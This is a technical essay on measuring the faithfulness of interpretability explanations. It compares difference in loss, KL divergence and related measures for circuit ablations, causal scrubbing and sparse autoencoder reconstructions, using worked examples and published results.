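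Each swap counts as a hit or a miss, so misses cannot offset one another. A swap that should make a difference can also expose errors that harmless swaps do not. However, the measure does not account for confidence, so an answer with a probability of 51% counts as much as one with 99%.

The table gives the value of each output measure for the two examples:

| Measure | Inputs A and B | Three answers |
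|---|---|---|
| Difference in loss | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute change in loss | 0.693 | 0 |
| Average KL divergence | 0.358 | 0.416 |
| Mean total variation | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mean normalized Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| Share of inputs with a different top choice | 100% | 0% |

KL divergence, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence are positive in both cases, because each is zero only if the full distributions match. The choice among them depends on other properties, such as how heavily each weights extreme errors.

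### An argument for averaging first

Some current measures of faithfulness still average performance over inputs before comparing models. The faithfulness score in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for instance, has the same form as loss recovered. If performance is the probability of the correct answer, both models in the example with inputs A and B average 0.6, so the altered model gets a perfect score of 1.

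Wu and colleagues defend this order. They measure how strongly a change in the prompt affects the outputs of the circuit and the original model, then compare the two effects. They prefer to total the effects over all prompts and compute a single relative error from the totals, rather than compute a relative error on each prompt and average the errors. They give two reasons. Methods for finding circuits usually average the importance of each connection over many prompts, so a score based on totals measures what those methods are designed to find. Also, dividing by a tiny original effect inflates the error, as described earlier.

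The second reason is a valid objection to averaging relative errors, but researchers can address it without letting errors cancel. Suppose the original model's effects on two prompts are 0.02 and 1.98, and the circuit's are 0.10 and 1.90. The gap is 0.08 on both prompts, but the relative errors are 400% and 4%. Their average, 202%, makes the circuit look very inaccurate. The effects total 2.00 for both the model and the circuit, so the error based on totals is 0%, which makes the circuit look perfect. Adding up the absolute gaps and dividing by the total original effect avoids both problems and gives an error of 0.16 / 2.00, or 8%.

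The first reason is weaker, because a method that averages over prompts may well find circuits that are right only on average, and a test that averages in the same way would not reveal their errors on individual prompts.

### Averaging over random replacements

In resampling ablation and causal scrubbing, the effects of different random replacements can cancel within a single input, as they can with the absolute change in loss. Using KL divergence does not by itself prevent this.

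Suppose the original model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. Depending on the replacement, the altered model gives the first answer either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. If the researcher averages the altered distributions first, the result is 0.5, which matches the original exactly, and the KL divergence is 0. If the researcher instead computes the divergence for each replacement, it is:

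0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats

The other replacement gives the same value, so the average is also 0.51. In general, averaging the outputs before computing the divergence never gives a larger number than averaging the divergences, because the negative logarithm is convex.

Averaging the outputs over many random replacements before taking the divergence tests whether the altered model gives each answer as often as the original in the long run. Averaging the divergences instead tests whether individual replacements leave the output unchanged. The hypothesis that a component is irrelevant implies that no replacement changes the output, so the average of the divergences is the appropriate test. It is also easier to estimate, because one random replacement per input gives an unbiased estimate over the dataset.

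Most published methods compute the KL divergence for each input before averaging. Conmy and colleagues pair each input with a corrupted version, take activations outside the circuit from the corrupted run, and average the KL divergences over the pairs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* also computes the KL divergence for each combination of an input and a corrupted input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also score the altered model against the original model's predictions and compute the loss on every random draw before averaging. But they warn against reading the result as a measure of how much the model needs a component. A random replacement removes information about the current input and also inserts information about another input, which is false for the current one. They call this second effect spoofing. In the example above, the original model is undecided,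 and each replacement makes the altered model confident without justification. The divergence of 0.51 nats could arise even if the component gave the original model no useful information about this input.

Their alternative replaces the activation with a single constant, chosen to minimize the average loss against the original model's predictions. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better, because the score for random replacements is an average of the scores for individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it. This proof requires computing the loss for each replacement before averaging. If a researcher averaged the outputs first, the random replacements in the example would score 0, which could beat every constant.

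Li and Janson tested components of GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 17.7% of the loss with resampling. They attribute the excess loss under resampling to spoofing. A large divergence under resampling can therefore greatly overstate how much useful information the component carries, though it still refutes the claim that swaps are harmless. But Li and Janson acknowledge that using the best constant may activate mechanisms that the model does not normally use for the task.

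### The direction of the comparison

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the original model is evenly split between two answers, and the altered model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is 1.61 nats with the original first and 0.64 nats with the altered model first. If the original model is the confident one and the altered model is evenly split, the two values are reversed.

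When the original model comes first, the divergence is especially large if the altered model nearly rules out an answer that the original gives a real chance. Putting the altered model first reverses these roles. Putting the original first is the natural choice for explaining its behaviour, because its probabilities then determine which answers count most. Conmy et al. and *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* both do this.

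In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) write the divergence with the circuit first, but in training they replace it with a cross-entropy loss, on the grounds that the full model's output is fixed. That substitution is valid only if the full model comes first. Comparing KL scores from different papers therefore requires checking how the scores were computed, as well as the printed formulas.

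### Infinite values

If the altered model gives zero probability to an answer that has a positive probability under the original model, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. This makes KL useless for networks that give all the probability to one answer, such as the artificial graph that returns the first of two bits. Scrubbing changes that graph's answer in half of the runs, and each change has an infinite divergence. The average is therefore infinite, as it would be if only one run in a million changed. For such networks, the share of runs in which the answer changes is far more informative.

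Some networks do not output probabilities. Conmy and colleagues tested two small transformers that a compiler had built to carry out known algorithms, one of which reverses a list of numbers. For these networks, they measured the squared distance between outputs instead of KL divergence.

In theory, a language model avoids the problem because softmax gives every token a positive probability, but computers round extremely small numbers to zero. Wu and colleagues found that this happened often, even with high-precision arithmetic, and produced infinite divergences for Pythia-160M, a small language model. They therefore left KL out of their main results, although their experiments with it pointed to the same conclusions.

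A standard way to avoid the rounding problem is to calculate the logarithm of each probability directly from the logits, without calculating the probability first. In single precision, a probability of e^−200 would round to zero, but its logarithm is −200.

### Nearly certain answers

Even finite values can be hard to interpret when a model is almost certain of its answers. Suppose the original model is certain of one answer and the altered model switches to another. The divergence is 6.9 nats if the altered model gives the original answer a probability of one in a thousand, and 13.8 nats if it gives it one in a million. The divergence doubles, although the altered model almost always gives the new answer in both cases. The normalized Jensen–Shannon divergence is above 0.99 both times.

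Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found this kind of instability in a related setting. They tested whether a model's written reasoning accounts for its final answer, or whether the answer also draws directly on the prompt. They blocked the direct route from the prompt to the answer and measured the KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after. A larger divergence should mean that the model relies more on the direct route.

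In a model trained to repair faulty code, which had become nearly certain of its answers, the KL divergence depended strongly, but not monotonically, on the remaining uncertainty. A gradient-based measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt, varied much more smoothly. Jia and colleagues conclude that large KL values can partly reflect the instability of comparing sharply peaked distributions.

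A second KL score ranked two models in the wrong order. It measured how much a model's answer distribution changed when the model could not use its written reasoning. The researchers compared the models on questions where adding a hint had changed the answer. According to four AI judges, the first model acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and the second in 54.3%. The first model should therefore have depended more on its reasoning, but its KL score was lower.

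This evidence is limited because a smoother measure is not necessarily more accurate, and a model's real reliance on the prompt may vary with its confidence. Acknowledging a hint is also only an indirect sign of how a model reaches its answer. Jia and colleagues still recommend KL as a supplementary measure, particularly for researchers who can see a model's outputs but not its internals. The arithmetic is the same in tests of circuits, so when models are very confident, researchers should check whether a few extreme values dominate the average KL.

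### Comparing tasks and models

An average KL divergence of 0.7 nats can be very poor on one task and good on another. If there are two possible answers and the original model is certain of the right one, an altered model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has a divergence of 0.69 nats. If there are 50,000 possible tokens and the original model is certain of one, an altered model that spreads its probability evenly over them has a divergence of 10.8 nats.

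Mondorf and colleagues had this problem when comparing circuits for ten string-editing tasks, such as copying or reversing a sequence. They judged KL unsuitable because it has no upper limit, and defined faithfulness as 1 minus the normalized Jensen–Shannon divergence. They report both measures for circuits of several sizes on two of the tasks, copying a sequence and repeating it twice. The two measures do not always agree. At one setting, the circuits had similar KL, 0.687 for copying and 0.737 for repeating, but their faithfulness was 0.833 and 0.734. At another, the copying circuit was slightly better by KL (0.120 against 0.121) but worse by faithfulness (0.943 against 0.951).

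An upper limit alone does not make scores comparable across tasks. In the example above, the altered model that gives every answer equal probability has a normalized Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.31 with two possible answers and almost exactly 1 with 50,000. A researcher could instead divide the average KL by that of a fully ablated model on the same task but, as with loss recovered, a very poor baseline would make the altered model look better than it is. If the ablated model has a divergence of 10 nats, an altered model with a divergence of 1 nat appears to recover 90% of the original's behaviour, even though 1 nat can be a serious change.

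Comparing models of different sizes is even harder. Much of ordinary text is easy to predict, and a large model may need only a small part of its internal structure to get the common words right. Removing most of a large model's internal structure might therefore produce the same average KL as removing much less of a small model's. Reducing loss by a given amount also takes more training as models get better, so raising a model's loss from 1.5 to 2.0 nats typically undoes far more training than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0. A given average KL doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of training either.

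## When difference in loss and average KL agree

The difference in loss and average KL can be equal, even though only the difference in loss depends on the labels. Both are averages of ln p(y|x) − ln q(y|x), the amount by which the alteration lowers the log-probability of an answer. They differ only in how much weight each answer gets.

Let d(y|x) be the true label distribution, meaning the probability that y is the correct answer to input x. The difference in loss weights each answer by d:

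difference in loss = E_x [sum over y of d(y|x) × (ln p(y|x) − ln q(y|x))]

Average KL has the same form, with p as the weight instead of d. Subtracting one from the other gives an equation that links them:

difference in loss = average KL + E_x [sum over y of (d(y|x) − p(y|x)) × (ln p(y|x) − ln q(y|x))]

The last part is a correction term. Its first factor, the original model's error, is positive for answers that the model underrates, and its second is positive for answers that the alteration makes less likely. The term is therefore negative when the alteration tends to favour answers that the original model underrates.

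In the earlier example with inputs A and B, the correction is +0.358 on A and −1.075 on B, so it averages −0.358. Average KL is 0.358, and the two add up to a difference in loss of 0.

If the original model's probabilities are exactly right, d − p is zero everywhere and the two measures are equal. Suppose the model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 0.8, that answer is correct 80% of the time, and the alteration lowers its probability to 0.4. The loss rises by 0.693 in 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the second answer is correct and its probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, so the loss falls by 1.099. The difference in loss is 0.8 × 0.693 − 0.2 × 1.099 = 0.335, which is also the KL divergence.

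The loss still rises on some examples and falls on others here, but the difference in loss measures the full change. A high average loss therefore doesn't by itself make the measure misleading. If the loss is high only because the text is unpredictable, and the model's probabilities reflect that, the correction term is zero. Cancellation can hide the change an alteration makes only if the original model's errors correlate with that change.

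It is enough for the probabilities to be right on average over each set of inputs that share the same pair of predictions from the two models, rather than on every input. Redwood Research's hash game breaks even this weaker condition, because the researcher's grouping of inputs leaks the answers into the altered model's predictions.

The difference in loss and the average KL divergence agree in the long run if tokens occur as often as the original model predicts, and otherwise they may not. The label gives a probability of 1 to the token that actually came next, so the difference in loss is an average over the tokens that occurred, whereas KL averages over all the tokens to which the original model gave some probability.

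Even when the two agree in the long run, KL is the less noisy estimate because it doesn't depend on which label occurred. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the KL divergence is always 0.335 nats, while the change in loss on a single label has a standard deviation of 0.72 nats, so an average over 100 labels would typically be off by 0.07 nats.

A similar equation holds for squared error. If the label is y, the original output is f and the altered output is g:

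difference in squared error = E[(f − g)²] + 2 × E[(y − f)(f − g)]

This explains two of the earlier examples. The model that returns a sum plus 2 always has the same error, which cannot correlate with the change, so the last term is zero and squared error reflects the whole change. When cos(x) replaces sin(x), the last term is −1 and cancels the average squared distance of 1.

### Mixing in a little of the altered model

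Nobody knows the true label distribution of ordinary text, so a researcher cannot check directly whether a language model's probabilities are right. A more useful condition comes from mixing the two models. For a number t between 0 and 1, define the normalized geometric mixture:

r_t(y|x) = p(y|x)^(1−t) × q(y|x)^t / Z_t(x)

Z_t(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The mixture is the original model at t = 0 and the altered model at t = 1. In between, it is what a researcher would get by averaging the two models' logits in the proportions 1 − t and t. Its average loss is:

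L(t) = E_x [−sum over y of d(y|x) × ((1 − t) ln p(y|x) + t ln q(y|x)) + ln Z_t(x)]

As t increases from 0, the first part of this expression changes at a rate equal to the difference in loss. The second part, ln Z_t(x), initially changes at a rate of sum over y of p × (ln q − ln p), which is minus the KL divergence. Together:

slope of L at t = 0 = difference in loss − average KL

If mixing in a little of the altered model cannot lower the loss, this slope is zero or positive, and the difference in loss is at least as large as average KL. If the difference in loss is small, average KL must be small too, so cancellation cannot hide a large change.

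When cancellation is complete, so that two different models have the same average loss, the mixture at t = 1/2 has a lower loss than either, by the average of −ln(sum over y of √(p × q)). In the example with inputs A and B, averaging the two models' logits gives the correct answer a probability of 0.62 on both inputs, and the loss falls from 0.570 to 0.478. So when an altered model matches the original's loss but has a large average KL, a researcher could improve on the original by averaging the two models' logits.

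### Well-trained models, narrow tasks and weak models

Training lowers a language model's average loss, so a well-trained model should have few easy improvements left on text like its training data. For some alterations, this can make the difference in loss exactly equal to average KL. One example is multiplying every logit by the same constant, which makes the model more or less confident throughout. Training could have made that change by rescaling the final layer. If training has reached a point where the slope of the average loss with respect to the weights is zero, the two measures are equal however large the alteration is.

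Alterations deep inside a network usually change the logits in ways that no adjustment of the weights could reproduce exactly. In these cases, mixing in a damaged copy of the model probably will not help, but this is not guaranteed. It is less certain on new text if the model has memorized its training data and become overconfident.

On a narrow task, the expectation can fail even for an excellent model. Training removes easy improvements to the average loss over all the training text, but some may remain on a small part of it. For instance, prompts about John and Mary are built so that one name is always correct. In ordinary text, other continuations sometimes occur, so a model does better by leaving them some probability, but on these prompts any extra confidence in the right name lowers the loss. If an alteration raises the probability of the right name from 0.7 to 0.85 and lowers that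 of the only alternative from 0.3 to 0.15, the loss falls by 0.194 nats while the KL divergence is 0.072. Such decreases can offset increases in loss on other prompts.

A weak model may have easy improvements left even on its own training distribution, such as removing a component that hurts its predictions more than it helps them. A strong model may also have easy improvements left on text unlike its training data, or after further training for another purpose.

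The correction term can also be positive. If the original model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a thousand and the altered model gives it one in a million, the loss rises by 6.9 nats but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. Correct answers with such low probability under the original model are rare if its probabilities are right. If they are common in the test data, the difference in loss can be much larger than average KL.

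### Sparse autoencoders as a test case

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to see how often the two measures agree in practice. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It reconstructs each activation by combining a few features, called latents, from a long list it has learned. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something recognizable, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

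The reconstruction is never perfect. To find out whether the missing part matters, researchers run the language model with reconstructions in place of its activations and measure how its predictions change. This is the same kind of test as an ablation, and the model running on reconstructions is the altered model. Many of these tests use ordinary text and models trained to predict such text, so difference in loss and average KL should agree.

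In an early comparison, Gurnee (2024) used 2 million tokens of text to test whether the reconstruction errors of autoencoders for GPT-2 small are worse than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point equally far from the true activation, one layer at a time.

In the residual stream, which carries the running total of all the layers' outputs, average KL was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstruction as with the random point, depending on the layer. The average increase in loss was 2 to 4 times as high. For autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention heads, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

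Gurnee also plotted the distribution of both measures over individual tokens. The whole distribution of KL values was higher for reconstructions, so a few outliers did not explain the gap. Changes in loss on single tokens are harder to interpret because they vary widely even when the original model's probabilities are right. In that case, the variance of these changes is at least about twice the average KL for small alterations, so an average KL of 0.1 nats implies a standard deviation of at least about 0.45 nats. The loss therefore falls on many tokens even though it rises on average.

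Gurnee concluded that reconstructions make systematic errors, and recommended KL as a standard measure because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. The conclusion about systematic errors depends on how the random points were chosen. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, point to follow-up work in which the gap disappeared when researchers moved the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. That result affects how to interpret the gap, but the two measures had agreed that there was a gap and roughly how large it was.

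### What current evaluations report

Loss is still the more common main measure. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders, measures reconstruction by loss recovered, with a baseline that sets the activation to zero. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) calls the increase in loss the primary evaluation metric for these autoencoders.

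Papers from 2026 differ in which measures they use. *Aligned Training* uses loss recovered and explained variance, which measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* relies mainly on explained variance and puts both loss and KL in an appendix. *C²R* adds a complementary KL score, but its formula puts the altered model first, so the equation linking KL to the difference in loss does not apply exactly.

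*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the raw increase in loss for nine language models. With standard autoencoders, the increase ranges from 0.080 nats for Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B. For GPT-2 it is 0.081 nats. If the mixture condition holds, meaning that mixing in the altered model could not lower GPT-2's loss, then average KL is also at most 0.081 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the average total variation is at most about 0.20.

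### Evidence that the measures agree

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, report loss recovered and average KL side by side. They trained a single autoencoder to work with four small language models, and compared it with dedicated autoencoders for each model and with three earlier shared methods. All four language models are base models, which means that they have been trained only to predict text, and the test data was educational web text. The table gives averages over the four models, with loss recovered subtracted from 100% so that lower is better in both columns:

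| Method | Loss not recovered | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated autoencoders | 3.7% | 0.274 |
| SharedSAE | 4.3% | 0.330 |
| USAE | 7.5% | 0.515 |
| Crosscoder | 11.8% | 0.869 |
| SPARC | 23.0% | 1.534 |

The two columns rank the methods identically and are nearly proportional. Each percentage point of unrecovered loss corresponds to 0.067 to 0.077 nats of KL, even though the worst method has more than five times the KL of the best. We would expect this pattern if the difference in loss and average KL were about equal. It does not prove that they are, because loss recovered is a ratio and the same pattern would appear if one were always half the other.

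The agreement also holds within each language model. Comparing the five methods in pairs on each of the four models gives 40 comparisons, and the same method does better on both measures in 38 of them. In one exception, the methods nearly tie, at 92.5% and 92.3% of the loss recovered and a KL of 0.503 and 0.501. In the other, on OLMo-2, the crosscoder recovers slightly more of the loss than SPARC (93.7% against 93.3%) but has a higher KL (0.569 against 0.522).

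The percentages aren't easy to interpret even when the two measures agree on rankings. The dedicated autoencoder for Llama-3.2 has an average KL of 0.399 nats, even though it recovers 93.7% of the loss, which sounds close to perfect. At that KL, two or three tokens sampled from the original model are typically enough to make it 2.7 times as probable a source as the altered model.

Difference in loss and average KL also agree in training experiments. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to minimize the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Karvonen added KL divergence to this objective for the last 25 million tokens of training, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The KL term does not use the actual next token, yet the increase in loss shrank by 20–50%. The short final stage mostly did as well as training on both objectives from the start, except in the sparsest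 setting, with 20 active latents per token.

### Where they come apart

In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) compared language models before and after pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. They took autoencoders trained on the intact models and applied them, without retraining, to the pruned ones. They pruned half of the weights in three ways. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda and SparseGPT also use the activations that each weight acts on to choose which weights to remove.

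In the SAEBench versions of the two measures, the loss score is loss recovered, and the KL score is 1 minus the average KL with reconstructions divided by the average KL with activations set to zero. If the original model's probabilities are right, the difference in loss equals average KL both with reconstructions and with activations set to zero, so the two scores are equal.

| Language model | KL score | Loss score |
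|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, intact | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-2-2B, intact | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B, intact | 0.972 | 0.975 |
| Pythia-70M, intact | 0.926 | 0.924 |
| Pythia-70M, SparseGPT | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Pythia-70M, Wanda | 0.880 | 0.909 |
| Pythia-70M, magnitude pruning | 0.642 | 0.874 |

The loss and KL scores differ by at most 0.003 on the intact models, but by 0.232 on Pythia-70M after magnitude pruning. Judging by the loss, the autoencoder still works fairly well on the pruned model, but the KL score shows that it changes the model's predictions a great deal.

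The gap between the two scores probably arises because the reconstructions improve some of the damaged model's predictions and harm others. The autoencoder learned from the intact model, so its reconstructions may partly undo the effects of pruning. The scores' different baselines could explain the gap alone only if the difference in loss were as large as average KL here. For that, setting the activations to zero would have to raise the loss by at least 2.8 times the average KL it causes.

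The two scores can be close even when the original model is badly damaged. Wanda left Gemma-2-2B with an average loss of about 5.4 nats, far worse than a working model of that size, but the KL score was 0.987 and the loss score was 0.984. This fits the equation, because a large error in the original model affects the comparison only if it correlates with the change the reconstruction makes. Scores this close to 1 also leave little room for a visible gap.

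The measures disagree most sharply in work by Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*. Their autoencoder does not stay at one layer. For each token, it reconstructs the activation at whichever layer matters most for the next prediction. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared it with methods that include TopK, a standard single-layer autoencoder, and RouteSAE, which also chooses among layers:

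| Autoencoder | Difference in loss (nats) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 |
| ScopeSAE after KL fine-tuning | +0.07 | 98 |
| TopK | +0.10 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | +0.11 | 83 |

The KL values are far too large to be nats per token. If they are totals over the 512-token sequences in the experiment, ScopeSAE's is about 0.97 nats per token and the others are between 0.16 and 0.21.

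ScopeSAE recovers 103% of the loss, the most of any of these autoencoders, so the model's loss is lower with it than without it. But the KL divergence of its output from the original model's is several times that of TopK or RouteSAE. Because KL is never negative, any fall in the average loss means that mixing in some of the altered model's output would improve the original.

Access to the correct next token does not explain the improvement, although the method uses that token to choose the layer and so could leak the answers, as in the hash game. When Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction instead, the difference in loss was −0.206, compared with −0.197 with the correct token.

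Their explanation is that the autoencoder discards parts of the activation that do not help the current prediction. When they put those parts back, the loss rose by 0.33 nats. The choice of language model may also have contributed. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was further trained to follow instructions, so its probabilities may well be inaccurate on the ordinary web text used in the test. The choice of model cannot be the whole explanation, because TopK and RouteSAE raised the loss of the same model on the same text.

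Zeng and colleagues argue that the high KL reflects sharper predictions rather than a worse reconstruction. Whether a reconstruction should preserve parts of a model that harm its predictions depends on its purpose, but a researcher who looked only at the loss would not know that the outputs had changed so much. In ScopeSAE's experiments, fine-tuning on KL brought the outputs much closer to the original model's, and the improvement in loss over the original disappeared. The same kind of fine-tuning lowered the loss in Karvonen's experiments, where the altered model's loss had started above the original's. In both cases, reducing KL moved the altered model's loss closer to the original's.

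## Should an explanation have to reproduce the model's noise?

Some researchers prefer expected loss to KL divergence even though they know that gains and losses can cancel. They object that KL counts every change in the outputs against an explanation, including changes they regard as noise. Redwood Research gave this reason for comparing average losses in causal scrubbing. A participant in the discussion under *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* described the choice as controversial even among the people who developed the method.

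### The case for expected loss

The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers often want to explain a single average, such as a model's low loss on a validation set (data held back from training).
2. Some of the variation in a model's outputs is noise that has no bearing on that average.
3. KL divergence penalizes an explanation for failing to reproduce this noise.
4. KL divergence therefore rejects explanations that are good enough for the researcher's purpose.

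Many published findings concern an average. Redwood Research gives the example of a network that does modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The analysis of that network explains why its loss is low on validation data. Other findings concern averages other than loss. For an image model with neurons that respond to curves, researchers explained the correlation between a neuron's activation and whether a curve's orientation was close to a particular angle.

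A defender of expected loss argued that explaining a model's average loss is useful because someone who understands why the model does well on the validation set may be able to predict whether it will do well on new data. If random variation in the outputs has no effect on that, a test should not require anyone to explain it. One of causal scrubbing's developers similarly favored loss as a measure, calling it "inherently meaningful" and saying that people rarely care about distance from the original outputs.

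Redwood Research illustrates noise with an untrained network that has random weights. Its outputs vary from input to input, but it does nothing interesting. Suppose such a network classifies inputs with two equally common labels. It gives the first label a probability of 0.6 on half of the inputs and 0.4 on the rest, with no relation to the correct labels. Its average loss is 0.714.

If a researcher replaces each output with the output on another random input, the average loss is still 0.714. But half of the replacements change a 0.6 to a 0.4 or the reverse, and each of these changes has a divergence of 0.081 nats, so the average KL is 0.041 nats. To reduce the average KL to zero, the researcher would have to explain which inputs get 0.6, and only the random weights explain that.

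Whether a KL test gives the wrong result here depends on the hypothesis. The outputs are unrelated to the correct labels, and the unchanged loss is the right evidence for that claim. But the outputs do depend on the inputs, so the hypothesis that they don't is false, and the test correctly rejects it.

Noise is a problem only for comparisons made input by input. A researcher could instead compare the distribution of losses before and after scrubbing. The untrained network would pass, because half of its losses are 0.511 and half are 0.916 in both cases. The false hypothesis about the model that returns a sum plus 2 would fail, because that model's error is always 2, while the scrubbed error is sometimes 0 or 4. The XOR hypothesis would still pass, because half of the errors are 0 and half are 1 before and after scrubbing.

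### Two inputs that share a neuron

Trained networks can have noise too. A network may represent more features than it has neurons, so that some neurons respond to several unrelated features, which then interfere with one another. Redwood Research analyses a small case in which a network has to compute ax₁² + bx₂² from two independent inputs that each average zero. It has only one neuron, which squares a weighted sum of the inputs and adds a constant:

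output = (cx₁ + dx₂)² + e = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂ + e

The squared terms are useful. The term 2cdx₁x₂ is interference, an error that comes from using one neuron for both inputs. Sharing the neuron is worthwhile if the inputs are usually zero, because the error occurs only when both are nonzero.

For example, let a, b, c and d be 1 and e be 0. Suppose each input is 0 in 90% of cases and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both inputs are nonzero in 1% of cases, and the interference is then +2 or −2, which gives a squared error of 4. The average squared error is therefore 0.04. If the network used the neuron for only one of the inputs, its lowest possible average squared error would be 0.09.

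The hypothesis is that the squared terms explain the network's performance, and it offers no explanation for the interference. Causal scrubbing therefore takes the interference from a random other example:

| Inputs | Share of cases | Original squared error | Average scrubbed squared error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both nonzero | 1% | 4 | 0.04 | −3.96 |
| All others | 99% | 0 | 0.04 | +0.04 |
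| Average | | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

The interference adds as much to the average loss as before, but it now affects different inputs. The mean squared distance between the original and scrubbed outputs is 0.08, twice the original loss. If we treat each output as the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the KL divergence is half the squared distance, so the average KL is 0.04 nats even though the difference in loss is zero.

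Redwood Research considers the unchanged loss the right result because the hypothesis correctly describes the network as representing both inputs in one neuron, despite the resulting errors. KL divergence counts against the hypothesis because the hypothesis doesn't predict which inputs have the errors.

Expected loss can also detect some kinds of structure in the part left unexplained. Suppose the network has another component that outputs −x₁x₂, which removes half of the interference. The original loss is then 0.01. If the hypothesis treats the interference and this correction as separate sources of noise, causal scrubbing samples them independently and the loss rises to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, which shows that the hypothesis leaves out some structure. But if the researcher treats the two terms as a single unexplained remainder, the loss stays at 0.01 and the test doesn't detect the correction.

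### The reply

One commenter on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* thought that a high KL in such cases shows that the explanation is inadequate. If a researcher claims that a combination of two nodes computes a function f, when it actually computes f plus a multiple of another function g, the commenter wanted the measure to show that the claim is wrong. Otherwise, researchers could propose almost any explanation and dismiss the discrepancies as small random fluctuations in the loss.

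The commenter also imagined a hypothesis that a network uses only the sign of a certain activation. If that is true, doubling the activation should not change the outputs. If it does, the network also uses the activation's size, even if the average loss stays the same.

In the same discussion, one of causal scrubbing's developers used similar reasoning against the complaint that the method is too strict. The developer did not see how a hypothesis could be true if the swaps it permits were not harmless. But by "harmless" the developer meant that the average stays the same, not that the outputs do, as the commenter meant.

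The commenter's reading fits most mechanistic claims better. The claim that the network uses only an activation's sign implies that doubling the activation changes no output. A researcher who relies on average loss has evidence only for the weaker claim that the activation's size does not affect average loss.

The two sides also disagreed about how much information a test should keep. The defender of expected loss argued that if the goal is to explain a single number, the test should not require an explanation of anything else. The commenter replied that having only one number to explain does not determine how to compare the mechanisms that might produce it. Average KL is also a single number, but it is an average of comparisons between outputs, whereas the difference in loss compares two averages that have already lost most of the information.

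The commenter's strongest point is that effects that cancel out on one dataset may not cancel out on new data. Suppose a heuristic affects 10% of the inputs, lowering the loss by 1 on half of them and raising it by 1 on the other half. Its net effect is zero, so an explanation that omits it still reproduces the average loss. If the heuristic also affects 10% of the inputs in a new dataset but raises the loss by 1 on all of them, it raises the average loss by 0.1. Similarly, a memorized pattern left over from training might do no net harm on one dataset and ruin performance on another.

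The commenter expected such cases to be fairly common. A network that has learned a general solution may check for many exceptions that hardly matter on a narrow dataset. If an explanation leaves out everything with no net effect on the loss, the solution may look narrower than it is, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it will not generalize.

The shared neuron shows how this can undermine the original reason for explaining an average. Suppose that in a new dataset x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and are still zero 90% of the time. The interference is now +2 in 10% of cases, so the average squared error is 0.4, ten times as high as before. A researcher who knew that the interference equals 2x₁x₂ could have predicted this increase, but one who had treated it as random noise with an average squared error of 0.04 would not have.

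Running causal scrubbing again on the new data would not reveal the problem. Scrubbing would take the interference from other examples in the new dataset, so the scrubbed loss would also be 0.4. The hypothesis would pass on both datasets, even though it does not explain why the loss is ten times as high on one of them.

Measuring KL on the original data would have shown the researcher that something was missing, but not what the missing part would do on new data. It also can't detect a mechanism that never affects the outputs on the original data. Testing with KL accepts fewer incomplete explanations than testing with expected loss, but it also rejects some that leave out only variation that will never matter.

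### How to tell whether something is noise

The case for ignoring noise depends on researchers being able to recognize it before they have explained it. An unchanged average loss isn't enough to identify noise, because it shows only that increases and decreases in loss balance. The inputs x₁ and x₂ exactly determine the interference in the shared neuron, even though it looks random to someone who doesn't know them.

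Researchers can look for structure by measuring the difference in loss on subsets of the data. In the example, splitting the data in the right way would show that the loss changes by −3.96 when both inputs are nonzero and by +0.04 otherwise. If the difference were close to zero on many varied subsets, researchers would have better grounds for calling the remainder noise, at least on data of that kind. But a researcher who does not know what the neuron computes may not think of the subset that matters.

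The distance between the outputs doesn't answer the question either, because it measures how much the explanation leaves out, not whether the omission matters. If a researcher replaces part of an output with an independent draw from that part's distribution, the mean squared distance is always twice that part's variance. In the example, it would be 0.08 whether the interference was an accident of sharing a neuron or something the network used for another purpose.

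The distance also depends on the kind of ablation. If we set the interference to zero, its average, instead of resampling it, the distance halves to 0.04. The loss then falls from 0.04 to 0, so the altered model does better than the original. Resampling preserves the average loss the interference adds, but makes the outputs differ more from the original ones.

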